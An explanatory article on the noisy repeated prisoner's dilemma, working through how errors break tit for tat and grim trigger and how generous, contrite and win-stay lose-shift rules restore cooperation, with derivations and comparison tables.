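# Noise, forgiveness and error correction in long repeated interactions among agents

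## Repeated games, errors and the main strategies

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use repeated games to study how cooperation lasts between parties who could gain by cheating each other in any single encounter. The players may be firms that set prices, states that arm against each other or, more recently, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In real interactions, a payment sometimes fails or a friendly act looks hostile. Game theorists call such accidents noise, and they study how it affects cooperation and which rules of behaviour restore it.

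### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind its name. In his story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

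Stripped of the story, the prisoner's dilemma gives each of two players a choice between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). They choose at the same time. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, the game looks like this, the player's own payoff coming first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

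The standard names for the four payoffs are the temptation to defect against a cooperator (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1), and the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 per round, less than 3.

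### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

A player who will meet the same partner again has something to lose by defecting. How much the player can lose depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. If δ is constant, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The same mathematics covers an endless game in which players value each round a little less than the one before.

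The simplest way to see the effect is to suppose that the partner plays grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates against this partner earns 3 in every round that takes place, and so expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 5 once. From then on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and each remaining round brings 1. The expected total is

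T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. At δ = 0.25, defecting is worth more, at about 5.3 points compared with 4 for cooperating. The threshold of 1/2 is low because it corresponds to a game that lasts only two rounds on average. The player also has no reason to wait and defect later, because with a constant δ the future looks the same from every round.

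A milder threat requires a higher δ to sustain cooperation. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. A player who defects against it once and then cooperates earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, before cooperation resumes. Defecting once is therefore unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

None of this makes cooperation certain. A player who cooperates with a partner who always defects gets 0 instead of 1, so two players who always defect also have no reason to change, however long the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the folk theorems, a family of results in which repeated play has a great many such stable outcomes, from no cooperation to full cooperation. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many laboratory studies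 and found that people are more likely to cooperate when the payoffs and the continuation probability can support cooperation, which agrees with the theory at least in direction.

This argument fails if the players know which round is last. Suppose both know that the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In round nine both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so cooperating now cannot earn cooperation later, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Each player finishes with 10 points instead of 30. Theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it also works if the players do not know the exact length but share the knowledge of some upper limit. A constant continuation probability avoids the problem because no round is ever certain to be the last.

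However, backward induction requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. Each must stay sure even after the other has cooperated for several rounds, contrary to the theory's prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

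### Two kinds of error

So far every action has gone as planned and both players have seen it correctly. Errors can break either assumption. Suppose Ana and Ben email each other their lecture notes every week.

One week Ana means to send her notes but saves the message as a draft. This is an implementation error, in which a player intends one action but carries out another. Ana and Ben both know that she sent nothing, but only Ana knows that it was a slip.

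Another week, Ana does send her notes, but Ben's spam filter catches them. This is a perception error, in which one player acts as intended but the other sees or understands the action wrongly. Ana now believes that both cooperated, Ben believes she let him down, and neither knows they disagree. Game theorists call this situation private monitoring, which a later section covers.

Models differ in what players know about errors. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a computer sometimes reversed a participant's choice. Participants were told when their own choice had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. The economist Robert Sugden analysed players with the same information, who can make up for a mistaken defection by being more cooperative afterwards. In other models, players cannot recognise even their own errors.

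Perception errors raise a further difficulty because players can infer their partner's action from their own payoff. If Ben scores 3 in a round, he can work out from the payoff table that Ana cooperated, whatever he thought he saw. A model of misperception therefore has to hide the payoffs or add noise to them. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor added a random amount to the payoff for cooperating alone, so that a player who infers the partner's action from its own score is sometimes wrong.

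The error rate, ε, is the probability per player and round that an action flips or that the other player misperceives it. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau call it the noise level and apply it to actions that come out as the opposite of what the player intended. Since both players can err, the chance of at least one error in a round is nearly twice ε when ε is small. The main error rate in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues was 1/8, which makes this chance 15/64, or about 23 percent. Errors can also run in only one direction. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a player who means to cooperate may fail, for example for lack of resources, while an intended defection always succeeds.

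### Strategies as four numbers

A strategy for a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history. Many well-known strategies are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. The player's own action comes first, so P(C|CD) is the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected. These probabilities don't cover the opening move, which some authors add as a fifth number, as in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors in repeated games* (2021). All the strategies in the table below except always defect open with cooperation.

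The last column of the table gives each strategy's actions in the three rounds after its partner defects once. The partner cooperates in all other rounds, whatever happens.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Next three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C, C, C |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D, D, D |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | D, C, C |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | g | 1 | g | C, C, C with probability g; otherwise D, C, C |
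| Grim trigger (approximate) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D, D, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D, D, D |

Tit for tat and its generous version respond only to the partner's last action, so in each strategy the first number equals the third and the second equals the fourth. Generous tit for tat cooperates after its partner defects with a fixed probability g, called its generosity. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is often set to about 1/3.

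Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a high payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a low one (1 or 0). In the table's example, it earns 0 when the partner defects, so it switches to defection. The partner has gone back to cooperating by then, so win-stay, lose-shift earns 5 and keeps defecting. If the partner had defected again, both would have earned 1, and win-stay, lose-shift would have returned to cooperation.

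Grim trigger does not quite fit the notation, because it depends on whether a defection has ever occurred, whereas the four numbers depend only on the previous round. The version (1, 0, 0, 0) keeps defecting only because its own last action was a defection. The two behave alike without errors, but errors can make them differ in two ways. First, a player using (1, 0, 0, 0) who defects by accident goes on defecting although the partner did nothing wrong. Second, if both players later cooperate by accident in the same round, that player starts cooperating again. Fudenberg and colleagues, among others, define grim trigger so that a defection by either player sets it off, which removes the first difference but not the second.

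Implementation errors are easy to add. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, replace each probability p by

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With a 1 percent error rate, tit for tat becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). A tit-for-tat player who always acts as intended but misreads 1 percent of the partner's actions would have the same four numbers, so one cannot tell from the actions alone which kind of error occurred.

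The two players' sets of four numbers are enough to calculate how a game goes. After a round in which the first player cooperated and the second defected, the first cooperates with its probability for CD and the second with its probability for DC, since each lists its own action first. The probability that both cooperate next is the product of these two numbers. Repeating this calculation for every pair of outcomes gives a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If ε is above zero, any outcome can follow any other, and over a long game the four outcomes settle into fixed proportions that do not depend on the opening moves.

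### Leniency, forgiveness and generosity

Leniency means not retaliating against a first defection, while forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having retaliated. Writers often use "forgiving" for both. When Fudenberg and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies after their experiment, many wrote that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection, which the researchers called leniency.

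A strategy can be forgiving without being lenient, and vice versa. Tit for tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes the first defection at once and stops as soon as the partner cooperates. One variant of grim trigger is lenient but unforgiving, because it waits for two consecutive rounds that contain a defection and then defects for ever. Ordinary grim trigger is neither lenient nor forgiving. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row by the partner, is both.

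Strategies also differ in how readily they forgive. After a partner defects, tit for tat returns to cooperation only once the partner has cooperated. T2 defects twice after any defection and then cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that leniency requires more than one round of memory, because a player who remembers only the last round cannot tell a partner's first defection from the tenth. This applies to deterministic strategies, but a strategy that uses chance can look lenient without the longer memory. Generous tit for tat lets any defection pass with probability g, whether it is the first or the tenth. The player looks lenient when it lets a first defection pass, and forgiving when it ends a run of retaliation. An observer who sees a single act of cooperation after a defection can't tell whether a lenient rule or chance produced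 it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matched each program with every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries and used games of 200 rounds. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which won. The second tournament drew 63 entries from people who knew the earlier results, and tit for tat won again.

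For the second tournament, Axelrod hid the length of the games so that no program could exploit a known last round. He announced that each game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move, or a continuation probability of about 0.997. In practice, he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions. The field of entries suited it because the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time across all games, and many had been written to get along with strategies like tit for tat.

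Axelrod ran both tournaments without errors. The computer carried out every action as the program chose it and reported it correctly to the other program. According to Knight and colleagues, the lack of noise became one of the main criticisms of his study, because tit for tat copes badly with accidental defections.

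## What one error does to strict reciprocity

Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit for tat, and in round 2 Ana means to cooperate but defects by accident. In round 3 Ben copies that defection, while Ana copies his cooperation from round 2. In round 4 Ana copies Ben's defection and Ben copies her cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting. Such a run of defections is a retaliation echo.

The table shows Ana's action first in each round, with errors in bold.

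| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error | CC | **DC** | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| A second error ends the echo | CC | **DC** | CD | DC | CD | **CC** | CC | CC |
| A second error makes it worse | CC | **DC** | CD | DC | CD | **DD** | DD | DD |

Nothing in tit for tat ends the echo, so it lasts until another error happens. In round 6 Ana is due to defect and Ben to cooperate. If Ana's defection comes out as cooperation, both have cooperated and both go on cooperating. If Ben's cooperation comes out as a defection, both have defected and both go on defecting. The two accidents are equally likely. (If both happen at once, Ana and Ben only swap turns.)

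While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. In mutual defection, each earns 1. It is also harder to return to mutual cooperation from there, normally taking two errors, because one accidental cooperation only restarts the alternation.

The expected recovery time, the number of rounds from the error until both cooperate again, follows from these transitions. Let a be the expected number of rounds still to go after an alternating round, and m the same number after a round of mutual defection. Then

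a = 1 + [1 − 2ε(1 − ε)]a + ε(1 − ε)m

m = 1 + 2ε(1 − ε)a + (1 − ε)²m,

which gives m = 2/ε and a = (3 − 2ε)/(2ε(1 − ε)). At an error rate of 5 percent, the pair needs about 31 rounds on average to recover from a single slip. At 1 percent it needs about 150. Rarer errors start fewer echoes, but each echo lasts longer.

An echo occurs only when both players retaliate. If Ben always cooperates, Ana's slip affects only the round in which it happens. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculated long-run payoffs for several pairs of strategies when errors occur at a small rate ε. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula gives tit for tat about 3 + ε per round against always cooperate, so errors don't lower its payoff in that pairing.

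### How fast cooperation decays

Let c(t) be the chance that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round t. The player cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round and no error occurs, or if the partner defected and an error reverses the copied defection. Both players face the same odds, so

c(t) = (1 − ε)c(t − 1) + ε[1 − c(t − 1)].

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

c(t) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)[c(t − 1) − 1/2].

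The distance from one half therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε in every round. Both players mean to cooperate in round 1, which is the same as copying a cooperative round 0, so c(0) = 1 and

c(t) = [1 + (1 − 2ε)^t]/2.

With ε = 0.05, a player cooperates with probability 95 percent in round 1. By round 10 the probability falls to (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67 percent. It averages about 79 percent over the first ten rounds and approaches 50 percent in the long run. If the players misread each other's moves instead of making wrong moves themselves, the same decay starts one round later, because there is nothing to misread before the first move.

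To turn these chances into payoffs, one has to know how the two players' actions go together. Ana's action in round 4 is a copy of Ben's in round 3, which copied Ana's in round 2, which copied Ben's in round 1. Ben's action in round 4 goes back to Ana's in round 1 in the same way. The two chains never meet, so the actions in any one round are statistically independent, and the expected payoff in a round with cooperation rate c is

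Rc² + (S + T)c(1 − c) + P(1 − c)².

As c approaches 1/2, all four outcomes become equally likely and the payoff approaches (R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25. Over the first ten rounds at ε = 0.05, the payoff averages 2.74. Two players who always cooperate average 2.95 at the same error rate. The errors alone therefore lower the payoff only slightly, and most of the loss comes from retaliation.

When players move in turns instead of simultaneously, there is only one chain of copies, so a single error turns every later action into a defection until the next error. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied this version with a game in which cooperating takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 3. With a 5 percent error rate over 100 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5 points each, while two players who always cooperated earned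 190 each. The decay formula gives the same 104.5 if t counts single moves instead of rounds.

### Why the error rate does not change the end point

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit for tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". Mahadew and Shock still credit him with the result in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026). According to Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, Molander modelled the game as a Markov chain and found that two tit-for-tat players earn on average what a player choosing at random would earn. Such a calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every round. It gives the average over a very long game, whereas over ten rounds an error rate of one in a thousand does almost no damage.

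Glynatsi simulated 500-round matches at many noise levels, and the scores matched the claim. Five hundred rounds is enough at the 10 percent noise in her example code, where the cooperative opening raises the average cooperation rate by less than half a percentage point. Matches would need to be longer if errors were very rare. At one error per thousand actions, the formula still gives an average of about 82 percent cooperation over 500 rounds.

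The error rate ε affects only how fast cooperation falls toward one half. The excess over one half halves about every 7 rounds at an error rate of 5 percent, every 34 at 1 percent, and every 346 at 0.1 percent. Imhof and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the long-run payoffs. Most entries in their payoff matrix include a correction that grows with the error rate, but the entry for tit for tat against itself is exactly (T + R + P + S)/4. The entry is the same for tit for tat against win-stay, lose-shift, where one slip starts a three-round cycle in which one player defects alone, then the other does, then both do.

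The end point does depend on whether errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose cooperation turns into defection with probability α and defection into cooperation with probability β. Long-run cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is then β/(α + β), which is one half only if the two rates are equal. If errors only ever turn cooperation into defection, β is zero and no error restores cooperation. At a failure rate of 5 percent, cooperation then falls as 0.95^t, reaching 60 percent in round 10 and eventually approaching zero. Many real failures are of this kind. For example, payments bounce more often than people pay bills by accident.

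The effect is weaker in a mixed field of strategies, but still easy to see. When Knight and colleagues added 1 percent noise to their rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, tit for tat fell from first place to below tenth. Its cooperation rate dropped from 92 to 70 percent, and the average for the whole field dropped from 75 to 65 percent. One of the entries that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, included a mechanism for escaping alternating defections. The researchers note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the original entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included errors.

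### Grim trigger breaks down once

Two grim-trigger players cooperate until the first error by either of them. The chance that at least one errs in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)², so the expected wait is

1/[1 − (1 − ε)²]

rounds, or about 10 at ε = 0.05 and about 50 at ε = 0.01. The average is a little misleading, because the waits vary so much. At 5 percent, half of all pairs have had their first error by round 7, while about 36 percent get through ten rounds without one.

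If Ana defects by mistake, Ben defects in the next round and intends never to cooperate again. Ana still cooperates in that round because Ben has not yet defected. She then sees his defection and starts defecting too. Within two rounds, one mistake has normally ended cooperation for good. Later errors can still make a player cooperate, but a player who has been triggered ignores that cooperation.

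The table compares the chance that a player cooperates in each kind of pair.

| Pair and error rate | Round 10 | Average, rounds 1–10 | Round 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, 5% | 67% | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Tit for tat, 1% | 91% | 95% | 68% | 50% |
| Grim trigger, 5% | 43% | 67% | 6% | 5% |
| Grim trigger, 1% | 84% | 91% | 38% | 1% |

For grim trigger, the error rate does affect how much the players cooperate in the long run. The only cooperation left is accidental, so fewer errors mean less of it. The memory-one approximation (1, 0, 0, 0) does slightly better because it can resume cooperating after both players cooperate by accident. At 5 percent errors, this raises long-run mutual cooperation from 0.25 percent of rounds to only 2.5 percent.

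In the turn-taking game of Zagorsky and colleagues, two grim-trigger players earned 28.1 points each over 100 rounds, while two players who always defected earned 10 each. The researchers write that noise "will inevitably cause Grim to switch to always-defect", so nearly all of the difference comes from the rounds before the first error.

### Short games limit the damage

All of this takes time, and many interactions do not last long. With continuation probability δ, the expected share of cooperative actions between two tit-for-tat players is

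1/2 + (1 − δ)(1 − 2ε)/(2[1 − δ(1 − 2ε)]),

weighting each round by the chance that the game reaches it. At ε = 0.05 this is 85 percent for a game expected to last 4 rounds, 74 percent for 10 rounds and 54 percent for 100. The payoffs per round at the same error rate look like this:

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Two who always cooperate | Two tit for tat | Two grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
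| 0.75 | 4 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.95 | 2.65 | 2.17 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.95 | 2.32 | 1.33 |
| No end, no discounting | – | 2.95 | 2.25 | 1.15 |

If δ instead stands for discounting in an endless game, the figures are the same, but cooperation between a tit-for-tat pair eventually falls to 50 percent. The rounds with less cooperation come late, so they have little weight in the total.

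Strictness also protects against players who mean to defect, which the table doesn't show. Against a partner who always defects, with the same 5 percent error rate, tit for tat earns about 0.67 more per round than always cooperate in a game expected to last 4 rounds. In the same game, two tit-for-tat players earn about 0.13 less per round than two unconditional cooperators. With 100 expected rounds, the advantage against a defector rises to about 0.89, but the loss between two tit-for-tat players rises to 0.63. A player who expects a short game therefore has much less reason to adopt a more forgiving rule, and an observer of a short game sees little of the loss that strictness causes.

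Errors hurt grim trigger sooner. Zagorsky and colleagues found that even in games of ten rounds with 5 percent errors, a player who always cooperates can earn more against grim trigger than grim trigger earns against itself. The unconditional cooperator ignores grim trigger's errors, so only the cooperator's errors can end the cooperation, whereas between two grim-trigger players an error by either one can end it.

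## Rules that restore cooperation after an error

A retaliation echo ends only when a player stops copying the other's last move. The player who suffered the defection can cooperate anyway, the player who defected by mistake can accept retaliation without answering it, or both can treat a clash as a signal to start over. The table shows what happens when Ana and Ben use the same rule and Ana defects by accident in round 2, with no further errors. Ana's action is listed first, and the error is in bold.

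| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit for tat, Ben forgives | CC | **DC** | CC | CC | CC |
| Generous tit for tat, Ben retaliates, Ana forgives | CC | **DC** | CD | CC | CC |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | **DC** | DD | CC | CC |
| Contrite tit for tat | CC | **DC** | CD | CC | CC |
| Tit for two tats | CC | **DC** | CC | CC | CC |
| All-or-none, two rounds | CC | **DC** | DD | DD | CC |

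### Generous tit for tat

After Ana's slip, Ben cooperates anyway with probability g. If he retaliates instead, Ana gets the next chance to forgive. Each round has probability g of ending the retaliation, so recovery takes 1/g rounds on average, or 3 rounds at g = 1/3 and 10 at g = 0.1. Further errors at a rate of 5 percent raise the average at g = 1/3 only to 3.1 rounds, compared with 31 for tit for tat.

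In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Ethan Akin proves that two players always return to mutual cooperation once errors stop if three conditions hold. Both players must keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, neither can gain by exploiting the other, and each must have a nonzero chance of cooperating after any defection by the other. Tit for tat and grim trigger fail the third condition because they always defect after the other player defects.

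The long-run cooperation rate c of a generous pair follows from one equation. With g = 1/3 and ε = 0.05, a player cooperates with probability 0.95 after the partner cooperates. After a defection the probability is 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35. Hence

c = 0.95c + 0.35(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.35/0.40, or 87.5 percent.

More generosity would raise this figure, but it would also give Ana a reason to defect on purpose. To find how generous Ben can be before that happens, suppose that Ana knows his g, that the game is very long and that no errors occur. Ben reacts only to Ana's last action, so by a result that Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, one of her best replies depends only on her own last action and involves no chance. She therefore needs to compare only always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two.

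If Ana always defects, Ben cooperates with probability g in every round. She gains nothing compared with mutual cooperation as long as

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

If she alternates, she earns T when she defects, because Ben is responding to her earlier cooperation. In the next round she cooperates, and Ben forgives her with probability g. Over the two rounds she gains nothing if

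T + gR + (1 − g)S ≤ 2R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Ben has to satisfy both conditions, so the most generosity he can afford is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

At g = 1/3, occasional defection is more tempting for Ana than constant defection, because alternating earns her exactly 3 per round and constant defection earns her 2.33.

Molander derived this limit in 1985. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same rule in 1992 by simulating a population in which successful strategies spread. The philosopher Patrick Grim summarises their result as showing that generous tit for tat, rather than tit for tat, wins in the end once errors are possible. But in their simulation, tit for tat first had to drive out the defectors against whom a generous player would have done badly.

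The limit on generosity is lower in shorter games. With continuation probability δ, Ana gains 2 points now from a single defection and loses 3(1 − g) points in the next round, if there is one. The limit becomes g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 0.11 at δ = 0.75. It falls to zero at δ = 2/3, and below that even tit for tat fails to deter a single defection.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

When Ana defects by accident, she earns 5 and keeps defecting. Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the error. The round of mutual defection adds to Ben's loss. Over rounds 2 and 3, Ana earns 6 points, as much as she would have without the error, while Ben earns 1.

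Two such players always intend the same action, since each means to cooperate if their last actions matched and to defect if they differed. Their actions match unless exactly one of them errs, which gives a probability of 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.905. The long-run cooperation rate is therefore

0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.095 = 0.8645,

or about 86.5 percent.

Few simple rules reliably restore cooperation after an error. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. As errors become rare, only three of them approach full cooperation against themselves: always cooperate, win-stay, lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only win-stay, lose-shift can be stable against every alternative. This stability requires b ≥ 2c in a game where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's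 by b.

Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors. Against a partner who always defects, it alternates between cooperation and defection, earning 0 and 1 while the defector earns 5 and 1. To deter constant defection, mutual cooperation must pay at least as much as the defector's average, so 2R ≥ T + P. The payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 lie exactly on that boundary. At an error rate of 5 percent, the defector averages 2.93 points per round, compared with 2.78 for each player in a win-stay, lose-shift pair.

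Learning agents learn to exploit this weakness on their own. Mahadew and Shock had two kinds of learning agent play 5,000 rounds against win-stay, lose-shift with the same payoffs. At every nonzero error rate they tried, cooperation collapsed because the agents learned to defect, but the agents' scores stayed high because their payoffs alternated between 5 and 1.

Nowak and Sigmund, who made the case for win-stay, lose-shift in 1993, counted its exploitation of unconditional cooperators as an advantage. After one accidental defection against an unconditional cooperator, a player using the rule keeps defecting until another error occurs, which keeps unconditional cooperators from multiplying.

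### Contrite tit for tat

Contrite tit for tat makes the player who erred responsible for restoring cooperation. The rule, which goes back to Robert Sugden and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, gives each player a good or bad standing. A defection is justified only if the player is in good standing and the partner is in bad standing. Players start in good standing, lose it by defecting without justification, and regain it by cooperating once. A contrite player defects when it is justified and otherwise cooperates.

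Ana's slip in round 2 puts her in bad standing. In round 3 she cooperates and Ben justifiably defects. Her cooperation restores her standing and his defection leaves his intact, so neither has grounds to defect in round 4. Over rounds 2 and 3, each player earns 5 in one round and 0 in the other. Ben's retaliation thus compensates him for his loss, and it ends there because Ana does not retaliate in turn.

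To get the long-run rate, let v be the share of rounds that begin with exactly one player in bad standing. Any other round leads to such a round if exactly one player slips, with probability 2ε(1 − ε). The situation persists only if the player in bad standing slips again, with probability ε. So

v = 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − v) + εv,

which gives v = 2ε/(1 + 2ε). In these rounds one player intends to cooperate and the other to defect, so cooperation averages one half. In all other rounds both intend to cooperate. The overall rate is

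(1 − ε)(1 − v) + v/2 = 1/(1 + 2ε),

or 90.9 percent at ε = 0.05. Contrition beats both generosity at g = 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift on this measure, and it does so without letting deliberate defections pass.

However, the rule also requires both players to agree on who defected first and whether that defection was justified. They still agree after an implementation error but not after a perception error, as a later section explains.

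### Longer memories

Tit for two tats, which needs two rounds of memory, does not retaliate against an isolated defection, so one mistake disrupts cooperation for only one round. At a 5 percent error rate, two such players cooperate 94.7 percent of the time, nearly as often as two unconditional cooperators. However, a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation never provokes retaliation. Without errors, that partner earns 5 and 3 alternately, an average of 4 per round, while the tit-for-two-tats player averages 1.5.

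Glynatsi and colleagues calculated how forgiving a strategy with a longer memory can be. They call a strategy a partner if it never defects first and no opponent can gain by deviating from full cooperation with it. In a game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, a partner that remembers one round can cooperate after a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. For a partner that remembers two rounds, the limit is 1 − c/(2b) after one defection, averaged over the two rounds in which it could have occurred, and 1 − c/b after two. For b = 3 and c = 1, these two limits are 5/6 and 2/3. Tit for two tats always cooperates after a single defection, so it exceeds the one-defection limit whenever c is above zero.

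The same pattern holds for a player who counts the partner's defections over the last n rounds. Each defection has to lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb), so a longer memory allows a milder reaction in each round. With ten rounds of memory and b = 3c, the player can forgive an isolated defection about 97 percent of the time. This is still enough to remove the gain from defecting, because the defection stays in memory for ten rounds. Over those rounds the partner can expect to lose n × c/(nb) × b = c, exactly what it saved by defecting.

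In 2017, Christian Hilbe and colleagues looked for rules that cooperate with copies of themselves, correct errors and retaliate against defectors. Their all-or-none strategies cooperate only if both players' actions matched in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1, this is win-stay, lose-shift. With k = 2, a constant defector earns 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, or 2.33 on average, which removes the weakness described above. But each error leads to two rounds of mutual defection, and long-run cooperation at 5 percent errors falls to 78.7 percent.

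Some rules correct errors without letting an opponent get ahead in the long run. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) presents a deterministic one. The player follows tit for tat until it makes an error of its own, then does the opposite of the partner's last action. It returns to tit for tat once both cooperate or the partner defects twice in a row while the player cooperates. If Ana plays this way, Ben plays tit for tat, and Ana defects by mistake, their moves are DC, DD, CD and then CC, with Ana's move listed first.

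*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a search through all of the roughly 1.84 × 10¹⁹ deterministic rules with three rounds of memory. About 7 trillion of them, or roughly one in 2.6 million, restore full cooperation when errors are rare and never let the opponent earn more than the player using the rule. Some 4.3 trillion of these also exploit unconditional cooperators. Within that smaller group, the most common recovery path, followed by 21 percent of the rules, is the contrite one, in which the player who erred cooperates, the other retaliates once, and both return to cooperation.

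### How the rules compare

The next table collects these rates for very long games with implementation errors at ε = 0.05. The last three columns show what a newcomer earns per round against a player who uses the rule. The alternator plans to switch between cooperating and defecting each round, whatever the partner does. Bold figures are higher than what two users of the rule earn with each other, so the newcomer would have an advantage among them.

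| Rule | Cooperation in an identical pair | Payoff in an identical pair | Always cooperate earns | Always defect earns | Alternator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 95% | 2.95 | 2.95 | **4.70** | **3.83** |
| Tit for two tats | 94.7% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1.49 | **3.68** |
| Contrite tit for tat | 90.9% | 2.90 | 2.82 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 87.5% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.45 | **2.90** |
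| Win-stay, lose-shift | 86.5% | 2.78 | 1.58 | **2.93** | 2.25 |
| All-or-none, two rounds | 78.7% | 2.62 | 0.42 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| Tit for tat | 50% | 2.25 | **2.81** | 1.33 | **2.43** |

The two rules at the top cooperate most but are also the easiest to exploit, so cooperation within a pair is a poor guide to a rule's overall merit. Contrite tit for tat does best here, since none of the three newcomers gains against it and its users still cooperate about nine times in ten. Generous tit for tat at g = 1/3 is slightly too generous once errors occur, because the limit was derived for interactions without errors.

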